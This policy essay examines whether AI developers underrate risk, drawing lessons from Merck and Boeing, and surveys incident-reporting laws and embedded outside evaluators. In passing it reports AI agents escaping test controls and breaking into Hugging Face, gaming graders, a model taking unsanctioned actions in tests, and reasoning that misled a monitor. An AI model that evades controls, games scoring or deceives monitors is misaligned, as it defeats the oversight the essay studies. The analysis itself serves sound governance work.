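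In a November securities filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By then, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it, though she had not seen the unredacted evidence. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The filing was more candid than the August report, perhaps because research had sped up in between or because a company can be sued for misleading its investors.

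### When outsiders checked the ratings

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk ratings. The first was in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe.

| Review | Risk | Anthropic's rating | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions by Claude models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible | Agreed |
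| March 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible | Agreed, but doubted that the tests would catch all misbehaviour |
| May 2026 | Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed, but not on the evidence given |
| November 2026 | Automation of research by models up to July 2026 | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed the early warning threshold |

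METR accepted the overall rating in all four cases, which counts against the idea that Anthropic greatly understates its risks. But METR often found the argument for the rating weaker than Anthropic did. In March, METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

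The May review found a clearer fault in Anthropic's evidence, which relied partly on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it also criticised the survey's small sample and framing. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because later tests supported the rating, as did the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research. The counting error was small, but it favoured the answer the company wanted, and nobody at the company had caught it.

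In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning. Even if a company's overall risk ratings are right, a bias in applying thresholds could therefore delay the precautions those thresholds are meant to trigger.

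Developers sometimes underestimate risk because they don't know that a safeguard has failed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discovered an eleven-month gap in this protection, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic corrected a previous risk rating once it learned of the gap. The misjudgement was sincere, since the company believed the filters were running, and nothing suggests that commercial pressure caused it.

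### Evidence against a simple story of optimism

Leaders of AI companies describe the dangers of their own products in terms that few executives in other industries would use. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". According to Brinsa, Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026.

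These statements are evidence that developers are not generally blind to risk. Developers may still disregard it, because someone who expects a 25 per cent chance of disaster and keeps building has decided to run that risk on behalf of everyone else. Executives may also be optimistic about their own companies in particular, believing that AI is very dangerous in other companies' hands but much safer in theirs, which gives them a reason to hurry.

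Developers are sometimes at least as candid as outsiders in estimating their own progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that many outside experts, including people at METR, had expected less acceleration from AI than Anthropic reported. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in September. But faster research impresses investors and alarms regulators, so Anthropic had commercial reasons both to overstate this figure and to understate it.

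Anthropic has also published findings that damage its reputation. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs in the British institute's July incident. The institute had already made the incident public, but Anthropic could have said much less about it. Anthropic's first account of the four incidents in its own tests blamed its procedures more than its models, and it later partly withdrew that account. Commercial pressure might bias a developer's first reading of the evidence in this way without biasing its final one.

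Companies have also sometimes put caution ahead of commercial interests. Voss reports that OpenAI paused its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra received the highest danger rating for hacking under OpenAI's own framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of their work.

In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, accepting a lower score on a hacking test. This probably lost it little business, because few ordinary customers buy a model to attack computers. Moonshot also planned to let anyone download the model, so it could not have restricted the model later.

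### Merck and the rofecoxib trials

In other industries, lawsuits and official investigations have opened companies' files and made it possible to compare private beliefs with public statements. This happened to the American drug maker Merck, which began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. The drug was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and in 2000 VIGOR, a trial with about 8,000 patients, confirmed this in a comparison with the older drug naproxen. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

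There was no placebo group, so the difference could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck publicly favoured the second explanation, since naproxen, like aspirin, can reduce clotting. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents about a third in high-risk patients. If naproxen did as well as aspirin, patients taking neither drug would have had about 6 heart attacks, and rofecoxib would still have more than tripled that number.

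Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, seems at first to have accepted the worse explanation, writing in a March 2000 email that the heart problems were "clearly there" and were caused by the way the drug worked, as the company had feared. A former federal judge hired by Merck's board to investigate later concluded that executives had come to believe the naproxen explanation in good faith. If he was right, the company moved from a correct belief to a mistaken one that protected a product with sales of $2.5 billion a year.

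Other cases look more like concealment. Psaty and Kronmal (2008, *JAMA*) used documents from lawsuits to study two placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In an internal analysis in April 2001, Merck counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to the drug and 12 among those assigned to a placebo. In July, it gave the FDA an analysis showing 29 and 17 deaths, which left out most deaths that occurred after patients had stopped treatment. Counting only deaths during treatment is a recognised method, but here it made the difference look much smaller, and Merck did not promptly send the FDA the April count.

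In 2004, a trial of whether Merck's painkiller rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel found that it nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks and similar events compared with a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug. Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *The Lancet*, pooled the earlier trials and found that the danger had been clear by the end of 2000. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years' sales of the drug, to settle most of the American lawsuits. Despite the prospect of such lawsuits, Merck had not run a trial designed to measure the danger while it was still in doubt. The lesson for AI developers is to commit before a test to what each result would mean, because a company with a product to protect can usually find another explanation afterwards.

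### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus won large orders for a more efficient version of a competing aircraft. To save airlines money, Boeing wanted the MAX to fly so much like the existing 737 that pilots would not need simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software took its readings from a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made the software push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. Both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

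Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds and correct it, so it classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major". Under the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one must be rarer than once in a billion. A mistaken assumption about pilots could therefore relax the required reliability by a factor of 10,000. An investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

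The FAA relied heavily on Boeing employees to check the company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. That year, after test flights, Boeing changed flight-control software so that it could move the aircraft's tail about four times as far, and many FAA staff did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

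Some Boeing staff withheld what they knew, while others seem to have sincerely trusted a wrong assumption about pilots. Liability gave the company strong reasons to be careful, and the grounding of the 737 MAX eventually cost it more than $20 billion. Hardly anyone who judged that risk correctly would have taken it to save the cost of a second sensor.

A frontier developer that rates its own model is in a similar position to Boeing's authorised employees, except that in most countries no agency has to approve the model afterwards. Several later decisions also depend on the assumptions behind its ratings, such as how quickly staff will notice a misbehaving agent. Independently checking one of these assumptions might be more useful than repeating the whole assessment.

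### Regulators have biases of their own

The FAA also judged the 737 MAX poorly. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It issued instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. China and the European Union then grounded the MAX before the United States did. The House investigation also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Economists call this capture, meaning that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate.

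An agency that has approved a product, or promised the public that an industry is safe, has its own reasons not to re-examine the risks. The FDA knew the results of VIGOR, a trial of rofecoxib, in 2000 but did not get the heart risk onto the drug's label until April 2002. David Graham, an FDA scientist, told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about the drug. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

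Political pressure may push risk judgments in either direction. Because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). But governments also want to use these models. Voss reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August, a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company, though a second case was still pending. An agency that answers to the same president could find it hard to rate models on safety alone.

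Regulators can also be too cautious. A patient harmed by an approved drug can identify the drug and ask who approved it, while a patient who dies waiting for a good drug may never learn that it existed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find a single case in which Congress had investigated the agency for failing to approve a new drug. Officials who expect to be blamed for approving a harmful drug, but not for holding back a good one, will tend to hold back good drugs.

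In the example based on Shavell's model, a regulator that treated harm as five times its true size would waste about $8.10 per party on excessive care, on top of the $1.50 lost by setting one standard for everyone. A developer would have to treat harm as only about a third of its true size to do as badly. A regulator that strongly fears blame could therefore do worse than a fairly optimistic developer, at least where the harm is as limited as in this example.

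For now this fear has less influence on AI than on drugs, because the British and American testing bodies do not approve models. It would have more influence under an approval system like the one California is considering. An agency could reduce the fear by publishing estimates of the harm its delays cause.

### How to find out

A register of forecasts, like the one suggested for measuring how much developers know, would also give the best evidence on this question if developers and independent evaluators rated each model's risk before seeing each other's ratings. Developers' ratings that were consistently lower than the evaluators', followed by outcomes worse than the developers had predicted, would show that developers were too optimistic. If the evaluators consistently rated risk higher than the outcomes justified, they would be too pessimistic.

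The four reviews in the table are too few to show whether developers lean optimistic, and they all concern one company. METR also read Anthropic's argument before forming its opinion, which may have brought their views closer together. A company's control over publication can also distort the record. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although the company removed nothing. If a developer and an evaluator were equally likely to err in either direction, the developer would be the more optimistic one in all of five disagreements about 3 per cent of the time. A useful record would need at least five clear disagreements, ideally from several companies.

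Distinguishing a company that ignores risk from one that misjudges it also requires access to its private ratings. If a private rating matches the independent one but the company understates the risk in public or acts as if it were smaller, the company is ignoring what it knows, and liability should help. If the private rating is itself too low, the company has misjudged the risk, and damages alone will not correct that. Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research looks more like public understatement than a mistaken belief. Its private best estimate was close to METR's figure of 1.97, but the public version left out most of the uncertainty.

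Researchers could also isolate commercial pressure by comparing how accurately developers rate the risks of internal models and of models they are about to sell. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's August report also covered an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. If the prospect of sales distorts judgement, ratings of internal models should be more accurate. This comparison would be imperfect because an internal model that speeds up research is valuable too. Researchers could also compare the accuracy of ratings made just after a rival's launch with that of ratings made in quieter months.

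## What reporting laws bring to regulators

The informational case for liability assumes that regulators don't learn what developers know. In the example based on Shavell's model, a uniform standard costs $1.50 a party more than the ideal because the regulator cannot tell the parties apart. If reports revealed each party's risk at a cost of 20 cents a party, and the regulator could then set a separate standard for each, the loss would fall to 20 cents. Regulation would then do better than liability whenever parties took into account less than about 82 per cent of the true harm, compared with 60 per cent without reports.

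### Why silence should give a company away

In theory, a government may not need to demand this information. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that sellers with good news will disclose it unprompted, and that buyers will then treat silence as bad news.

Suppose models have risk scores spread evenly from 0, the safest, to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it, and customers prefer safer models. If no developer published its score, customers would assume a score of 50, so any developer with a lower score would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume that the remaining developers, with scores between 50 and 100, had a score of 75, so those with scores below 75 would publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has no reason to publish, and customers assume that any developer that hasn't published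 has a score of 100.

The argument fails if customers cannot check the scores, because a developer with a score of 90 could announce a 10. Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's tests on an unreleased model, and the results depend heavily on how the developer ran the tests.

It also fails if disclosure harms the developer. Evidence about a model's hacking ability, for example, may help rivals or criminals. If publishing does a developer as much harm as 10 points of extra perceived risk, developers with scores above 80 stay silent. Customers assume that silent developers average 90, so a developer with a score of 81 would improve its reputation by only 9 points by publishing. If the harm rises to 25 points, half of all developers stay silent.

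The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence also becomes ambiguous when outsiders do not know whether a company has any information. Suppose a quarter of developers have not run the test and cannot prove that they haven't. Developers with bad results, in this example scores above about 67, then stay silent and pass for untested ones. Half of the silent developers have nothing to disclose. Anthropic was silent about its January 2026 break-in until August because it had not noticed the incident, but an outsider could not have distinguished this from concealment.

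Finally, voluntary disclosure depends on someone responding when a developer withholds information about risk. Customers may avoid a model that endangers them, but they have less reason to avoid one that endangers strangers. A reporting law uses a legal penalty instead of relying on customers to respond.

### Four laws compared

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require some developers to report. The table shows these laws as of December 2026.

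| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; some duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
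| What they report | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted yearly audit from 2028 | Serious incidents and corrective measures; under the Code, also a risk report on each model |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency; incidents also to the attorney general | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
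| How fast | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | As in New York | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| What counts as an incident | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | As in California | As in California | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure; serious security breaches |
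| Internal models | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered by the Code, but lawyers dispute the Act's reach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | As in New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three American laws share a definition. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

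- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that one incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon, an unsupervised crime or a loss of control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
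- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in its deadline. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident and, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains, requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours, starting when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a company cannot delay its report by prolonging its investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same trigger and will also require a yearly audit by an independent firm that can see unredacted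 documents.

All three state laws define the models they cover by the computing power used in training. If a developer trains an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the definition requires, the duty to report incidents does not cover that model. California's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the state's definition.

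The European rules require much more detail than California's. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the first report must also identify the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report with an analysis of the causes. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

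The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's general duty to report is binding. A provider may comply with the Act in another way, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that even the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that companies may have to disclose incidents that expose personal data or matter to investors. Otherwise, a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

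### What the laws have delivered

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Pho, California said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's definitions. The breach injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The deception category is the closest match, since the agents had evaded the controls on their test environment, but it applies only if a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

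New York and Illinois have copied the definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have produced a report either. New York could fix this without new legislation, because its law lets the new office consider further reporting requirements.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California for a stricter version of SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the amended law would also cover failed attacks.

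OpenAI had already recorded the Medicare breach when it made this request, but it did not email Services Australia for another 20 days. A company can sincerely support a reporting duty and still be slow to report when the law does not require it to.

Europe received more information. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", according to a European Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

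The AI Office can also ask questions of its own. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, disclosed in October that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review what developers send, but doesn't give it the power to demand more. Developers decide whether to amend a report when they learn more.

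The reach of the European power is uncertain, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest how far the Act applies. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may not have to be reported. One reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased prototype. If all of them had, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the breach.

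The public record may understate what regulators have learned, because all three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. California may have received valuable reports that outsiders have never heard of. GovAI's finding that the public learned of recent incidents through other channels doesn't rule this out. However, the Hugging Face decision shows that the law missed at least one important case.

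### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's policy brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent reliably to whoever is running it.
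5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. One reason to count near misses is statistical. Suppose that one developer's models escape from their test environments 20 times a year and another's escape 5 times, and that one escape in 100 causes harm serious enough to report. If the law covers only harm, a regulator has an 82 per cent chance of receiving no reports from the first developer in a year and a 95 per cent chance of receiving none from the second, so the two will probably look the same. If developers must report every escape, the difference will be obvious within months.

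*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. In aviation, one such industry, American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar arrangement for AI could produce more candid reports from companies that fear lawsuits, but it would have to exclude recklessness so that developers couldn't escape punishment for it by confessing.

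The European Commission holds that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, this principle may not hold in practice.

Independent investigation matters because a company's own account may be incomplete or wrong. For example, METR and Redwood Research disagreed with OpenAI about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator that had received only OpenAI's account might have required better protection of test answers and done nothing about agents that try to fool the scoring. GovAI points out that the investigations were voluntary and limited, and that EU law does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of what companies learn.

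Such investigations depend on preserved data. The Code already asks companies to keep what they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, but a company may delete the underlying records before anyone recognises the incident. A retention rule therefore also has to cover ordinary runs for some minimum period.

### Sharing reports between states

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York pass confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to do this because its AI office will belong to the state's financial regulator. New York's law also lets the office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and keeps them exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law. California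 and Illinois name a narrower set of recipients: their own legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

Sharing reports would give the three states little new data from the companies, because the same developers will report the same incidents to all of them. The main benefit would go to the other 47 states, which would otherwise receive nothing, and to any state whose experts noticed something that New York had missed. New York could also alert other states within days of an incident, before California's 15-day limit had passed.

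Sharing reports with more recipients also raises the chance of a leak. California and Illinois restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. If New York shared such reports widely, developers might write vaguer summaries, and New York would learn less. It could reduce this risk by sharing incident reports with every state but detailed summaries only with states that have staff to study them.

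### Too many reports and too few readers

Near-miss reporting could overwhelm an agency if the law defines a near miss too broadly. Suppose the law had required Anthropic to report all 9.2 million suspicious records that Claude reviewed after the company's 2026 incidents. At ten minutes per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year could read 12,000 records, so the agency would need about 770 people to read one company's reports in a year. The agency could use AI to sort them, as Anthropic did, but Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors.

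OpenAI's wording would produce far fewer reports because it covers only threats to a third party's confidential information. It would leave out an incident in which a model defeated its developer's monitoring but did nothing else, though that might be the most useful warning of a later loss of control. A better rule might list a few events that staff can recognise without judging how dangerous they are, such as a model reaching the internet from a test meant to be isolated.

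Reports can also contain too little. If California's requirements had applied to the Hugging Face breach, a developer could have met them in one paragraph without mentioning the agents' motives. In a summary of internal risks, a developer might state that the risk was low and leave out the evidence for doubt, much as Anthropic did in its public statement about research acceleration. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith. To challenge a summary, the state would need staff who knew what to ask for.

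*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. Regulators also compete with AI developers for staff. One of the report's contributors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, while others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should make it easier to pay for expertise, but California's SB 53 has no such charge.

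Even a perfect report does not by itself make a developer more careful. In the calculation with the 20-cent report, the benefit came from setting a separate standard for each party. California's office can forward reports to other authorities, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a precaution, so the state can only use what it learns to write better laws later or rely on the developer to act.

Reporting deadlines also have no effect until the company has found an incident. OpenAI took about 55 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took roughly seven months to notice its January incident. Replacing California's deadline with New York's would save at most 12 days. The Code addresses discovery more directly by telling companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases, and to help outsiders report them.

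Victims and other members of the public can also report incidents confidentially in California, through a portal run by Cal OES' California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and the same narrow definition of an incident applies. Employees can disclose more, because SB 53 protects staff whose work covers safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even when no incident has occurred.

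Finally, the fines may be too small to make companies disclose damaging information. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation under the state laws and about $300 million under the EU's. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the expected state fine would be at most $100,000, which could easily be less than the business the company would lose if the incident became public. The state laws also require developers with revenue of $500 million or less to report incidents, but don't fine them for failing to.

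### Measuring what reports add

The best test of these laws is whether the reports reveal risks that were not already public. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of incidents from 1 January 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. California's summaries need only include anonymised, combined information, but the office could add how many incidents were public when the developer reported them, how many became public later and how many never did.

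If most reported incidents were new to the state, reporting would be giving regulators some of the private knowledge that makes liability attractive. If nearly all had already appeared in the news, the laws would be adding little, except that they may have prompted some of that news, since a company that must tell the state within days may decide to tell the public first. A total of zero could mean either that no serious incidents had occurred or that the legal definition had excluded them.

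Regulators could also estimate how many incidents companies fail to report. Suppose a regulator has 20 reports, and journalists, victims and researchers have independently found 10 reportable incidents. If 5 of those 10 are among the reports, companies seem to be reporting about half of all incidents, so the estimated total is about 40. The real total would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely both to reach the press and to be reported.

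This method does not work for the summaries of internal risk, which describe a company's judgement rather than countable events. To find out what a summary omits, someone who has seen the company's evidence would have to compare that evidence with what the company told the state.

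## What outside evaluators learn inside AI companies

A company can compare its private evidence with its public statements at any time, but a regulator needs someone inside the company to do it. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. When a sentence in a risk report is vague, they can ask the engineer who ran the test, which a state official reading the same report cannot do.

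Some evidence can't go into a public report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that information about its safety work may help malicious actors or include commercially sensitive details, such as those about computing power and training. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

Evaluators can get other evidence only by talking to staff. In autumn 2026, one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try far more. Brinsa reports that another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. The difference matters because a speedup from AI may compound, while hiring has more obvious limits.

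### Looking before the final version

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models work covertly against their developers, argues that this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model in internal use might also tamper with the training of its successor.

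Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For instance, tests of the finished model would not reveal whether the company's monitors cover every use or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, which is a reason to examine records of the model's ordinary work inside the company as well as test results.

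Evaluators who can test earlier versions of a model can see how a problem developed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes past work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured their grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Someone who tested only the last version could have found this tendency but not that it had grown during training.

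Outside evaluators could look where Apollo argues they need to and still miss problems. OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any outside evaluator, and they still misread several warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

### The comparison with bank examiners

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic and cited banking as a precedent. American regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks to read internal records and question staff. Anthropic made the same comparison when it announced its arrangement with METR in October.

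The main difference between federal bank examiners and METR is their legal authority. Examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them can be a crime. Their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to hand over a file or delay a model.

METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners generally can't do. Bank examination reports are confidential, so examiners rely on their agency's power to make a bank change. An evaluator without that power relies on what it can tell the public, so redactions weaken it much more than confidentiality weakens an examiner.

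Regulators don't always use the legal power they have. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories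 fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are stronger than those METR had six weeks earlier. METR wrote the first draft of its September summary of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could then review and edit it.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal activity). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

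| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools, office and staff | No veto; redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected released and unreleased models, training records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
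| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Saved versions, training records and alerts from that run | Subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests | One report, with nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
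| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that appear inside models during training | Models' internal activity | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for delays before publication. METR's November assessment of Anthropic appeared a week after its staff finished their work at the company.

Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic either. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI.

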